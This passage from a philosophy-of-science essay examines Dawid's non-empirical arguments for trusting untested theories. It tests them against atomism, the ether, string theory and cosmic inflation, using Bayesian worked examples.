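Atomism is a less clear case of success for non-empirical reasoning. For most of its history it was speculation with little empirical support, and *Atomic weights* finds that people who wanted an empirical science were right to treat it with reserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, by the end of the nineteenth century nobody seriously disputed that the properties of chemical compounds depend on an atomic structure. The kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules, had impressive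 empirical success from 1860 until at least 1885.

But the kinetic theory also had difficulties, and physicists could explain many facts about heat and chemical reactions with thermodynamics, which assumes nothing about the structure of matter. The leading scientists Wilhelm Ostwald, Pierre Duhem and Ernst Mach rejected atomism. Jean Perrin's experiments of 1908 ended most of the remaining opposition. He used thirteen methods to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, and the results agreed. *Atom's empirical eve* (2007) reports that Ostwald changed his mind because of experiments by Perrin and J. J. Thomson, and that Duhem never did.

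Dawid (2020), in *The Role of Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment in the Acceptance of Atomism*, argues that the experiments alone do not explain why scientists accepted atomism. Most nineteenth-century scientists had thought that nobody could discover an object too small to observe. According to Ruiz de Olano and colleagues' summary of the study, supporters of atomism also had to persuade their opponents that no other account could explain the data, and they used all three non-empirical arguments to do so.

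If Dawid is right, non-empirical reasoning helped scientists infer from Perrin's data that atoms exist. That role is important, but the reasoning did not succeed without data. Before the experiments, such reasoning had failed to convince several of the best-informed scientists in Europe, who had a working alternative. The general claim that matter consists of discrete particles also held up better than more specific claims about those particles. Thomson had shown in 1897 that atoms contain smaller particles, so they were not the indivisible units many chemists had imagined.

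### The ether and Euclidean space

Nineteenth-century physicists were sure that light waves needed a medium, called the luminiferous ether. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations still describe electricity and magnetism, argued that if energy takes time to travel from one body to another, a medium must hold it on the way. He wrote that there could be no doubt that a material substance filled the space between the planets.

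Arguments of all three of Dawid's kinds supported the ether. Experiments on interference and on the speed of light in water seemed to have refuted the old alternative, that light consists of particles. Other familiar waves, such as sound and ripples on a pond, had a medium. Maxwell calculated the speed of waves in the medium he had devised to explain electricity and magnetism, and the result was within about 2 per cent of the measured speed of light.

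In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and found nothing like the effect they expected. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, needed no ether. Hendrik Lorentz continued to believe in an ether, but one that no experiment could detect. If we count theories with the same predictions as one theory, his theory is not a rival to Einstein's.

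One could defend Dawid by saying that Maxwell's unexpected result supported his equations, which survived, rather than the medium. This is probably true, but it is much easier to see in hindsight. Maxwell considered the medium indispensable. People who use these arguments about an untested theory need to know which part of it the arguments support, and the physicists who believed in the ether got this wrong.

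Immanuel Kant held that space is the form in which human beings perceive everything outside them, so we can know, before any measurement, that Euclid's geometry applies to whatever we may experience. His argument did not rely on a failed search for alternatives. He accepted that two straight lines enclosing a figure involves no logical contradiction, but thought that nobody could construct such a figure in intuition. Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published geometries in which Euclid's postulate about parallel lines fails. General relativity later gave physicists a reason to think real space is not exactly Euclidean. It predicts that starlight passing the edge of the sun bends by about 1.75 seconds of arc, half of which comes from the curvature of space. Astronomers confirmed the bending during the eclipse of 1919 and have since measured it far more precisely.

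Some of Kant's defenders reply that he was describing space as people perceive it, not the space of physics. That may rescue his claim, but the claim then can't support any physical theory. Euclidean geometry remains extremely accurate for builders and surveyors. Its record over two thousand years was excellent evidence that it was viable at the scale of buildings and fields, but much weaker evidence that it was viable near a star.

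### Which cases belong in the record

Suppose that a theorist lists ten past theories similar to hers and finds that eight of them succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession says that after s successes in n cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, and that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones. It gives her theory a probability of 9/12 = 0.75. A critic thinks ten other theories, all of which failed, were just as similar to hers. Including them makes 8 successes in 20 cases, which lowers the probability to 9/22 ≈ 0.41. The theorist might instead count only the three theories that share her theory's mathematics, all of which succeeded, which gives 4/5 = 0.80. All three calculations are correct, but the theorist and the critic disagree about which past cases resemble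 the new one. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

A record of success that everyone accepts may still support a different claim from the one at issue. Physicists call a theory natural if, roughly, its numbers do not need delicate adjustment to fit what we observe. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) accepts that naturalness has a record of success, but argues that the successes belong to one notion of it, which has independent grounds, and do not support another notion with the same name.

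Oriti objects that Dawid's meta-inductive argument requires more from history than a handful of famous successes, and he warns against cherry-picking. One would have to show that scientists trusted a past theory primarily for non-empirical reasons, and that such reasons rarely led them to trust the wrong theory, because "it is the success rate that matters". He adds that a field usually has several research traditions at once, so it may be unclear which of them a new theory continues. Most new theories develop some successful tradition, and if that were enough to earn support, the argument would support their rivals too.

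Van Dongen reads Dawid as counting general relativity among the theories that scientists endorsed for lack of alternatives and later confirmed, and he questions this case. Einstein checked the theory against the observed orbit of Mercury while developing it, and there were rival theories of gravity at the time. If that is right, general relativity was a success of theory and observation together, and does not belong in Dawid's record. Einstein's unified field theory seems at least as relevant, because he worked on it largely without data, and it failed.

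Both objections seem sound, and the damage could be large. Suppose a field produced ten successes and ten failures, but its histories discuss eight of the successes and only two of the failures. Someone who relies on those histories will count 8 successes in 10 cases and use a probability of 0.75, when the full record supports 0.50. A similar risk arises when philosophers defend inference to the best explanation by citing its past successes. *Against methodological continuity and metaphysical knowledge* quotes Alexander Bird's point that scientists inferred the existence of microbes and molecules before anyone could observe them. Estimating how reliable such inferences are would also require counting those that led to phlogiston and caloric, nonexistent substances that scientists once used to explain fire and heat.

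An unselected sample would avoid this bias. Historians would choose a field and a date, list every untested theory that had no known alternative at the time, decide how general a claim to score, and only then look up what happened. The case studies that Dawid and his critics rely on are not such a sample. Ruiz de Olano and colleagues, including Dawid himself, say that he made his statements about the history of high-energy physics "only in passing", although his defence of string theory depends on them. They call for closer historical work and introduce seven articles that begin it. But the articles examine particular episodes, methods and debates, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

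A small sample would leave a lot of uncertainty even if nobody had selected the cases. On Laplace's assumptions, someone who finds 8 successes in 10 should be 90 per cent confident only that the underlying success rate lies between about 0.53 and 0.92.

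## String theory and cosmic inflation as test cases

Philosophers have applied Dawid's three arguments to string theory and cosmic inflation, both of which physicists still dispute. No data specifically support string theory. Inflation, the proposal that the universe expanded enormously in its first moments, fits a good deal of data, but so do other accounts.

### What string theory predicts

String theory began in the late 1960s as a theory of the strong nuclear force. A better theory of that force replaced it in the 1970s, but by then some physicists had noticed that one vibration of a closed string has exactly the properties of the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity. String theorists now hope to describe every known particle as a different vibration of the same kind of string. As Clavin (2026) explains in *Physicists Found String Theory Without Even Looking for It*,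 the theory requires at least ten dimensions, and probing strings directly would require an accelerator roughly the size of a galaxy.

According to Cheung and colleagues, string theory predicts that particles scattering through gravity should produce a specific series of excitations with higher spins, at or below the Planck scale. This energy, at which quantum effects of gravity become strong, is about 10¹⁵ times that of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. They call experiment "the ultimate arbiter of all theories", but expect no help from it in the foreseeable future, or perhaps ever.

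### Does string theory have rivals?

The no alternatives argument for string theory rests on physicists' failure, after decades of searching, to find another theory that covers gravity and the other three forces. Polchinski gave a reason to expect this failure, arguing that replacing points with strings seems to be the only way to extend quantum field theory to all four forces while respecting principles such as causality. Wolf finds this case interesting only if the principles behind the standard model hold unchanged at the smallest scales and no unknown principle becomes important there.

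Rovelli, a leading loop quantum gravity researcher, objects in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that any theory lacks alternatives if suitable assumptions are made. Loop quantum gravity applies quantum theory to the geometry of space, so that areas and volumes come in discrete units. Its supporters also say their theory has no alternatives, given what they assume.

String theory and loop quantum gravity are meant to solve slightly different problems, since only string theorists require one theory to cover all the forces. Loop quantum gravity could therefore be completely right about gravity and still leave the other forces unexplained. A string theorist can reasonably say that it is not a rival because it does not meet her constraints.

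This defends the premise of her argument but does little to support her theory. If loop quantum gravity is right, string theory is wrong, whether or not anyone counts the two as rivals. Someone who gives loop quantum gravity a 0.3 chance of being right cannot give string theory more than 0.7, even if she is certain that nothing else meets the string theorists' constraints.

Asymptotic safety, which Steven Weinberg proposed in the 1970s, is closer to string theory's own starting point. It keeps quantum field theory and point particles, and assumes that the strengths of the interactions settle at finite values at very high energies. If gravity behaves this way, which nobody has proved, physicists do not need strings to remove the infinities.

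Dawid says that decades of intense work have not come close to completing any theory of quantum gravity. This is a problem for the no alternatives argument, which assumes that one theory is known to meet the constraints. String theorists have good evidence that their theory can combine gravity with other forces, but they have not shown that it reproduces in every detail the particles and forces we observe. It would be unfair to dismiss a rival theory for failing a test that string theory has not passed either.

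### Unexpected explanations and past success

Gravity is the best example of something string theory explained unexpectedly, since physicists built the theory for a different force. Wolf's other example is the entropy of black holes. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon. Entropy normally reflects the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, but nobody knew what the arrangements inside a black hole were. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count them for certain black holes and got the entropy that Bekenstein and Hawking's work predicted.

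String theory's calculation of black hole entropy is impressive, but nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. The calculation agrees with another theoretical result, and it covers idealised black holes, not the ones astronomers observe. Loop quantum gravity also gives an entropy proportional to the horizon's area, although its early calculations needed an adjustable number to get the right value. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid rejected the appeal to unexpected explanations in support of MOND because dark matter was a known alternative. Loop quantum gravity is a known alternative here, so by the same standard black hole entropy is weak evidence that string theory has few rivals.

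The meta-inductive argument relies on the record of the standard model. Physicists developed string theory with the methods of quantum field theory, which had led to a long run of confirmed predictions. Wolf points out that the argument must extend this record to a successor theory at a completely different scale, whereas the Higgs mechanism was a missing part of a theory already in use. Cosmologists extended general relativity over a similarly large range when they applied it to the whole universe, but they kept the same equations. String theorists have replaced point particles with strings, so the success of point-particle theories is weaker evidence for string theory.

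The same methods have also failed. In 1974, physicists used them to build the simplest grand unified theory, which merged three of the forces and predicted that protons decay. Experimenters looked for the decay and didn't find it, which ruled that version out.

The historian Sophie Ritson found that participants in the string theory controversy agreed on the theory's features but not on how promising those features made it. We would expect this if they differ over which constraints matter and which past theories are relevant. More information about string theory's mathematics would not settle such a disagreement. Wolchover (2026) calls the dispute a "forever war" in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*

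### The missing supersymmetric particles

Rovelli argues that string theory has also lost support for ordinary empirical reasons. He lists predictions by string theorists that turned out false: a negative cosmological constant, departures from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, and supersymmetric particles at energies the collider could reach. If finding these would have raised the theory's probability, failing to find them must lower it.

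Suppose a physicist gives string theory a 0.5 chance. She thinks the collider will find supersymmetric particles with probability 0.5 if string theory is right, and 0.1 if it is wrong. Then

P(string theory | found) = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83

P(string theory | not found) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 0.36.

She gave a discovery a probability of only 0.3, so the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Each equals 0.1 when multiplied by its probability. A theorist who would have celebrated a discovery can't consistently say that its absence makes no difference.

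Rovelli is right that the failure to find supersymmetric particles lowers belief in string theory, but whether it does so "dramatically", as he says, depends on how strongly the theory predicted them. Much of the expectation that they would appear at the collider came from naturalness arguments, and string theory is compatible with supersymmetry that appears only at much higher energies. If the physicist sets the chance of a discovery given string theory at 0.15 instead of 0.5, the failure reduces her probability for the theory only from 0.50 to 0.49.

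A person's initial confidence matters just as much. Rovelli reports that Polchinski put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5 per cent. With the first set of figures, the missing particles would lower that probability only to about 97 per cent.

Some physicists kept believing in supersymmetry because of a uniqueness argument. In *This Week's Hype*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and longstanding critic of string theory, describes a talk by the particle physicist Joanne Hewett. By his account, she said she had expected supersymmetry at the collider because of naturalness, and still believed in it because it is the only extension of a certain kind to the symmetries of special relativity. But the theorem she seems to have had in mind, by Haag, Łopuszański and Sohnius, gives no reason to think nature has any such additional symmetry.

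The cosmological constant could be a more serious problem. Wolf says that string theory seems generically to predict a negative value, whereas the universe's accelerating expansion suggests a positive one. String theorists disagree about whether the theory allows a suitable positive value. If they proved that it does not, existing astronomical data might be enough to refute string theory.

In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid admits that the hopes of the late 1990s for completing the theory were too optimistic, and that conceptual progress has slowed conspicuously. But he thinks the arguments for its viability "don't look weaker today than 25 years ago", which seems too generous. The missing particles should have lowered its probability at least slightly. The slow progress also suggests that the problem is very hard, in which case physicists could easily have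 missed a rival theory.

### One theory with many solutions

"String theory is the only theory" and "string theory has only one solution" are different claims. Newton's theory of gravity is a single theory, but it allows solar systems with any number of planets, so we can't work out how many planets ours has from the theory alone. In string theory, the extra dimensions must be too small to notice, and they can curl up in many ways, with various fields wound around them. Each stable arrangement, called a vacuum, has its own particles, forces and constants.

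String theorists once hoped to calculate all the parameters of the standard model from first principles. If only one vacuum were possible, they could in principle do so, and a single wrong number would refute the theory. But a commonly quoted estimate of the number of vacua is 10⁵⁰⁰.

Measurements then mostly rule out vacua rather than the theory itself. The observed cosmological constant, for example, is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than a simple estimate suggests. If the vacua have values spread evenly up to that estimate, about one in 10¹²⁰ has a value as small as ours, which would still leave 10⁵⁰⁰ / 10¹²⁰ = 10³⁸⁰ of them. Rovelli complains that string theory is so flexible that its supporters can adjust it to escape failed predictions. A favourable result does little to support a theory that would have survived any result.

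The no alternatives argument can support string theory only as a general framework, because each vacuum has a vast number of known alternatives in the other vacua.

String theory makes some predictions despite its many vacua. It predicts higher-spin excitations regardless of the details of the vacuum, though nobody can test for them. In the Swampland program, physicists also try to work out which particles and forces no vacuum could contain. *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry* (Elvang, Herderschee and Morales, 2026) cites this research as indicating that far fewer low-energy theories are compatible with quantum gravity than physicists had thought. If string theorists could prove that no vacuum allows something we observe, they would refute the theory without building a larger collider.

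### Deriving strings from general principles

Other physicists have tried to replace the failed search with a proof. In the approach they call the bootstrap, they start with general principles and work out which scattering amplitudes obey them. In the simplest approximation, particles interact by exchanging single intermediate particles, and the amplitude is a sum over the possible ones:

A(s,t) = Σ R(n,t) / (μ(n) − s).

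Here s is the square of the collision energy, t measures the momentum exchanged, μ(n) is the squared mass at level n, and R(n,t) is the residue. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano wrote down an amplitude of this type,

A(s,t) = Γ(−s)Γ(−t) / Γ(−s−t),

where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Physicists later recognised it as the amplitude for open strings, which have two ends. The Virasoro-Shapiro amplitude, which describes closed strings, matters more for quantum gravity because it includes gravitons.

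A bootstrap's result depends heavily on its assumptions. In *Stringy Dynamics from an Amplitudes Bootstrap*, Cheung and Remmen (2023) assumed a list of masses and obtained an infinite class of amplitudes that includes Veneziano's. In 2024, *A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings* derived the masses too, by assuming "level truncation". This means that at infinitely many values of t, all but finitely many levels cancel out. For example, setting t = −1 in Veneziano's formula leaves only −1/s, the contribution of a single level.

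If the amplitude also vanishes at high energy, its form is fixed except for three numbers. The rule that probabilities cannot be negative then fixes one of them. Requiring the amplitude to fall faster than any power of the energy fixes the other two, leaving only Veneziano's amplitude. But when the physicists weakened level truncation in four steps, the number of possible solutions close to Veneziano's rose from 1 to 5, 11, 18 and then 27. They warn that some or all of the additional solutions may be inconsistent.

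In *Uniqueness Criteria for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude*, Cheung and colleagues found a two-parameter family of amplitudes for closed strings. *Strings from Almost Nothing* then singled out both string amplitudes without assuming level truncation. The paper shows that the residues of any consistent amplitude in this approximation must be zero at certain points, and that an amplitude has more of these zeros if it falls faster with energy. Its two extra assumptions are ultrasoftness, which is the same rapid fall with energy, and the absence of any zeros beyond the required ones. Cheung and colleagues accept that additional zeros are "not inconsistent", and they give examples of amplitudes that the second assumption excludes even though they have the same masses and high-energy behaviour as Veneziano's. They regard that assumption as a way of defining the simplest consistent amplitude.

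Woit objects that nothing observed has either property, and that the physicists chose these assumptions because string amplitudes have them. One can accept his main point without his remarks about motives. *A Bootstrap Principle* itself describes such a fast decline as "impossible in a quantum theory of point particles". Assuming ultrasoftness therefore excludes every such theory before the proof begins. If someone gives each of the two assumptions an even chance, the probabilities that they are false add up to 1, so the proof guarantees no minimum probability above zero for string theory.

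Clavin reports that Cheung does not consider the work experimental proof, but thinks it is significant because the assumptions could have led to many different results and led to only one. This is fair as a claim about mathematics. Such short assumptions surprisingly determine the masses and the whole formula, and physicists now know which assumptions an alternative would have to violate.

Elvang and her colleagues instead assumed maximal supersymmetry, the largest amount possible in theories of their kind. They also required certain amplitudes to stay the same under mirror reflection, and found strong numerical evidence that only Veneziano's amplitude remains. But their theories do not include gravity, as Woit emphasises, and the known particles do not form a maximally supersymmetric theory. They also mention a consistent theory of point particles that the result does not cover because it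 violates the mirror condition.

*Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (2026) fully proved uniqueness for open strings using one additional property borrowed from string amplitudes, which it calls "very limited stringy input". In October 2026, *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* derived such properties from maximal supersymmetry and the mirror condition. It proved the general formulas that earlier papers had only conjectured. Given its assumptions about high energies, this turned the numerical evidence about open strings into a theorem.

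The same method does not single out strings when gravity is included, because another amplitude survives, with infinitely many spins at a single mass. To exclude it, the physicists have to assume that only finitely many spins occur at the lowest mass, m. The residue at that mass is then a polynomial, so it is finite at every value of t. But the formula has a factor that becomes infinite at t = m², and only a particle with squared mass 2m² can cancel that infinity. That particle introduces another infinity, which requires one with squared mass 3m², and so on. A further step excludes all other masses, leaving string theory's evenly spaced series of squared masses.

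The finite-spin assumption is reasonable, since *A Bootstrap Principle* argues that a state with infinitely many spins would have infinite extent and violate locality. But the proof for gravity needs finite spin as a separate premise. All these theorems also concern the simplest approximation, and mostly collisions with four particles in total. If loop quantum gravity describes our world, then our world's amplitudes violate at least one of the assumptions, and the theorems give no reason to think this impossible.

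### Cosmic inflation

Alexei Starobinsky and Alan Guth proposed inflation in the early 1980s, the theory that a field filling the early universe made it expand exponentially for a very short time. If inflation happened, space should be nearly flat, matter should be spread almost evenly, and small variations in density should follow a particular statistical pattern. Satellite measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, agree closely with all three predictions.

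The data still do not settle the matter, partly because inflation is more of a framework than a single theory. Wolf cites a survey that counted 74 models with only one field. Many models predict gravitational waves from the early universe, and the strength of these waves would help distinguish between the models. Astronomers have not detected the waves, but the limits they have set disfavour many of the simplest models.

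Wolf applies the three arguments in turn. He thinks it is too early to use the no alternatives argument, because physicists are still working on alternatives. In ekpyrotic models, for example, the universe contracted slowly before it began to expand, and the contraction also makes it flat and uniform. Such models tend to become unstable when contraction turns into expansion, and physicists have had to modify gravity or add another field to make them work. But they avoid an initial singularity and predict no significant gravitational waves. Dawid and the philosopher Casey McCoy largely agree with Wolf about the no alternatives argument.

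He considers the unexpected explanation argument strong. The temperature of the microwave background varies by only about one part in 100,000 across the sky. In the older big bang model, widely separated regions had never been in contact, so the model did not explain why their temperatures matched. If inflation occurred, they had been in contact before the expansion separated them. Guth was studying a different problem in particle physics when he realised this. Physicists then found that inflation would stretch tiny quantum fluctuations into the variations in density from which galaxies formed.

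Some of this support for inflation is empirical, because theorists used inflation to predict the pattern of the variations before anyone had measured it. The rest is weaker than Wolf suggests, because ekpyrotic models also explain the universe's flatness and uniformity. Inflation's ability to explain them is therefore poor evidence that it has few rivals.

Wolf and Dawid disagree mainly about the meta-inductive argument. Dawid and McCoy point to the success of particle physics, including its use of fields like the one inflation needs, and to the success of general relativity at scales far beyond those where physicists first tested it. Wolf replies that the standard model needed the Higgs mechanism to agree with observation, whereas the big bang model agrees with observation without inflation, given the right initial conditions. Those conditions look extremely special, but calculating how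 improbable they are requires a probability distribution over possible beginnings of the universe, and nobody has a well-established one.

He concludes that the non-empirical case for inflation is not yet compelling, because at least two of the three arguments have to succeed and only one clearly does. He allows that future developments could change this.

String theory would also have difficulty meeting his standard for the meta-inductive argument. Physicists need some way to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, but unlike the Higgs mechanism in the standard model, strings are not required to make a successful theory agree with known data.

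## Whether such reasoning weakens empirical practice

Several critics fear that scientists who accept non-empirical arguments will test their theories less and stop looking for others, so mistakes will last longer. They consider this a wider harm than too much trust in string theory, which may leave physicists wrong about one theory.

### Science and pseudoscience

The best-known protest is *Defend the integrity of physics*, by a mathematician and an astrophysicist (Ellis and Silk, 2014). They objected that some researchers had begun to argue openly that a theory needs no experimental test if it is sufficiently elegant and explanatory. They followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. They said that anyone who defends a theory should be able to name possible evidence that would make them abandon it.

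Physics Today's *Could the evolution of theoretical physics harm public trust in science?* reported two warnings. The first was that elegant ideas have misled people in physics who lacked data. Lord Kelvin, for instance, thought atoms were vortices, and Fred Hoyle thought the universe had always looked much as it does now. The second was about the public. Politicians and religious fundamentalists were already questioning climate science and evolution, and pseudoscientists might claim that their own ideas were also too good to need data.

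Ellis and Silk's article misdescribes Dawid, one of its main targets. They wrote that he thinks string theory "should be taken to be valid", but he claims only that it has become more probable. He also rejects elegance as a reason to trust a theory, and limits his arguments to theories that make predictions or eventually will. In the University of Richmond's *Physics is not in danger of abandoning empiricism*, a former doctoral student of Silk's complained that the article mixed well-argued points with muddled thinking.

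Dawid's arguments give little help to supporters of intelligent design, the claim that living things are too complex to have arisen without a designer. Lee Smolin, a physicist and critic of string theory, has compared string theory to intelligent design. Supporters of intelligent design could say that nobody has found a satisfactory alternative, but biologists have one, the theory of evolution, and intelligent design has no record of successful predictions to make up for this. They could exclude evolution by requiring that any explanation refer to a purpose, but then they would have to defend that requirement. People who have heard only that physicists trust an untested theory may not see the difference between the two cases, but Ellis and Silk cite no evidence on whether this has damaged public trust.

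Ellis and Silk's complaint is stronger against the multiverse, the idea that there is a vast number of universes with different physical constants. Supporters use the idea to explain why the cosmological constant is so small in our universe. Ellis and Silk reply that supporters could have given the same explanation whatever astronomers had observed.

Dawid partly agrees. In *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the editors of *Inference*, he explained that scientists can test non-empirical reasoning as well as theories. They have more reason to trust such reasoning when a theory they trusted on non-empirical grounds passes a test, and less when it fails. After 8 successes in 10 cases, Laplace's rule gives the next theory a 0.75 probability of passing, and one further failure would lower this to 9/13 ≈ 0.69. But nobody can observe other universes, so no result about them will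 ever enter the record. Dawid did not decide whether non-empirical arguments can support the multiverse. Ellis called the letter "a careful and reasoned analysis" and accepted that support for a theory can build up before any observation, as it did for gravitational waves.

The two men therefore disagree less about string theory than the 2014 article suggests. *Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?* (2016), by the physics blogger 4gravitons, likewise accepts the concept but objects to Dawid's examples, arguing that non-empirical confirmation is unnecessary for string theory, unwanted for inflation, and not yet merited for the multiverse.

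However, Dawid's way of testing the method is slow. He accepts that string theory may not be tested until the very far future. Theories that are hard to test enter the record late or never, so the record consists mostly of theories that were easier to test, which physicists may understand better.

### Established theories and promising ones

Rovelli accepts non-empirical arguments as a way to make what he calls a "preliminary appraisal" of a theory. He points out that Kepler trusted Copernicus's theory before it predicted the planets' positions better than Ptolemy's, and that Einstein trusted general relativity before astronomers saw the sun bend starlight. But he objects that Dawid uses "confirmation" both for preliminary appraisal and for the hard testing that makes a theory reliable. No sensible person would entrust their life to a prediction of string theory, as people routinely do with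 Newtonian mechanics. In the Bayesian sense of the word, he says, seeing one Chinese person at Piccadilly Circus confirms the theory that most Londoners are Chinese. He reports that some string theorists were all too happy to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation.

Rovelli also complained that Dawid fails to say that only empirical evidence can establish a theory. Dawid had already denied that conclusive non-empirical confirmation has ever occurred. He has since added that nobody should expect it in future physics either, and that strong empirical testing therefore remains the only path to conclusive confirmation. He suggests that readers who dislike the term "non-empirical confirmation" mentally replace it with "non-empirical theory assessment".

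They still differ over whether a scale of probabilities obscures the divide between established and speculative theories. Rovelli's own example shows that the divide is less clean than he suggests. He says that physicists trust the existence of the Higgs particle at "5-sigma", which he equates with a degree of belief of 99.9999 per cent. But five sigma describes the data. It means that if there were no new particle, random fluctuations would produce so strong a signal only about once in 3.5 million experiments. How strongly someone should then believe in the particle also depends on what she believed before. Suppose that an experiment has a 0.5 chance of producing such a signal if the particle exists. A physicist who gave the particle an even chance beforehand ends above 99.9999 per cent. One who gave it a chance of one in a million ends at

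(0.5 × 10⁻⁶) / (0.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.29 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.63.

The physicists who accepted the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 already had good reasons to expect such a particle, and some of those reasons were non-empirical.

In his letter, Dawid argues that trust in tested theories also depends on such reasons, and he gives the expansion of the universe as an example. In the late 1990s, two groups found a pattern in the brightness of distant exploding stars that suggested the expansion is speeding up. Nobody seriously doubted the measurements, but astronomers needed several years to rule out other explanations of them. Even then, they had to infer that there was no convincing alternative from the fact that they had not found one.

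But astronomers could use further observations to rule out many of the other explanations and needed non-empirical judgement only for the possibilities that remained, whereas string theorists have to rely on it for almost everything.

Dawid also replies that physicists now wait much longer for tests. When experiments normally settled a question within a few years, physicists lost little by ignoring the states between ignorance and knowledge, but they may now spend a whole career in such a state. He says that describing every untested theory as mere speculation would then misrepresent what is known. This is true if the intermediate probabilities are well founded, a condition he states himself. But if a physicist's probability for a theory rises from 0.108 to 0.116 after decades of failed searching, she misrepresents very little by saying she does not know whether the theory is true.

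### Attachment to a theory

Rovelli's more serious worry is psychological. People are blinded by their beliefs, he says, and pile up arguments for them.

Suppose ten considerations bear on a theory. Five each multiply the odds in its favour by 1.5, and the other five each divide the odds by 1.5. Together they cancel out, so someone who began with a probability of 0.10 should stay there. A theorist may assess every argument correctly but remember only the favourable five. She then multiplies her odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, which gives a probability of about 0.46.

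Experimenters can also be biased, but a person who dislikes a theory can run the experiment. Rovelli's favourite example is medicine, which in his view owes nearly all its success to testing remedies statistically instead of trusting arguments that they should work. He probably gives too little credit to clean water and better food, but a plausible treatment does differ from a tested one.

His evidence that string theorists have fallen into this trap is thin. It includes Polchinski's estimate of 98.5 per cent. In *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, the philosopher Cabrera (2018) doubts that Polchinski meant the figure seriously, since he also wrote that "these statistical games are fun, but they are not the real point". An anonymous reviewer told Cabrera that the figure was typical and that a generation of young physicists had learned to believe that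 string theory describes the world. Neither author cites a survey of what string theorists believe.

Theorists could reduce the danger by writing down in advance what would count as a rival and how much its discovery would lower their confidence. Oriti similarly thinks that scientists should use non-empirical criteria mainly to challenge their trust in a theory, because without experiments it is much easier to become set in that trust than to question it.

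### When belief discourages the search

Oriti's main proposal is a principle of proliferation, which he takes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and traces back to John Stuart Mill. Under this principle, scientists should construct as many alternatives as possible to the leading theory and develop them far enough that they could replace it, even when the leading theory is doing well. Individual scientists may still stick stubbornly to a favourite theory, as long as the community as a whole works on others.

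The principle is partly meant to improve testing, because a rival theory can suggest an experiment that nobody would otherwise have thought of. Feyerabend's example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. It conflicts with a strict reading of the second law of thermodynamics, but he argued that physicists could not have discovered this by measuring heat directly, because the amounts are too small. They needed the kinetic theory, a rival account of heat, to recognize the conflict.

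Oriti thinks the no alternatives argument has the opposite effect. When a community says a theory has no alternatives, he argues, it has usually dismissed some candidates for breaking its constraints or being underdeveloped. But how far a theory has developed depends partly on how many people have worked on it and how much money they had. If physicists treat the lack of developed rivals as further support for the leading theory, fewer of them will work on the rivals, which will then remain underdeveloped.

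The physicist's example shows how this weakens the argument. When the search had a 0.5 chance of missing all nine possible rivals, finding none raised her theory's probability from 0.34 to about 0.47. If few people look, the chance of missing them all may be 0.9, as it was in the hard search, and finding none then raises the probability only to about 0.36.

Suppose that, if there are nine rivals, each research group has a 0.1 chance of finding at least one of them within a decade, independently of the other groups. The support then depends on the number of groups:

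| Groups looking for rivals | Chance that all of them miss | Probability of the theory after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Acting on the argument therefore reduces the support it can gain later, but not the support it already has. Suppose that 22 groups search for a decade and find nothing, which raises the probability to 0.75, so 21 of them turn to developing the theory. If the remaining group finds nothing in the second decade, the probability rises only to 0.76. It would have reached 0.88 if all 22 had continued. Counting both decades equally, as twenty years of searching, therefore overstates the case. Real groups are also not independent, because physicists with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so even the first decade raises the probability by less than the table shows.

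Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, replied to his critics that recognising that such arguments matter gives scientists a reason to pursue alternative programmes rather than suppress them. The table supports him, since a failed search is stronger evidence when more people have searched. But an advocate of the theory has a weaker motive to search than the community does. In the original example, she has a 0.65 chance of ending at about 0.47 and a 0.35 chance of finding a rival and falling to 0.10. Her average is 0.65 × 0.47 + 0.35 × 0.10 ≈ 0.34, which is where she began. She can therefore expect to learn something from searching, but not to make her theory look better. If she mainly wants support for it, she will do better to let others search and cite their result.

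Oriti also suggests rewarding theorists for bringing a theory closer to a test, and thinking less of a theory if many attempts to connect it with observation have failed. These changes would directly counteract the harm that Ellis and Silk fear, and Dawid could accept them without giving up any of his three arguments.

### Reasons to work on a theory

Cabrera thinks that both sides have confused believing a theory with pursuing it. Scientists can rationally work on ten incompatible hypotheses to find out which is right, though they cannot rationally believe all ten. They can also pursue a theory they know to be false or inconsistent, or an idea still too vague to believe. Cabrera argues that when physicists speak of "trust" in string theory, they may mean either that it is probably right or that it deserves more work. Even Smolin, one of the theory's harshest critics, agrees that it deserves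 some work.

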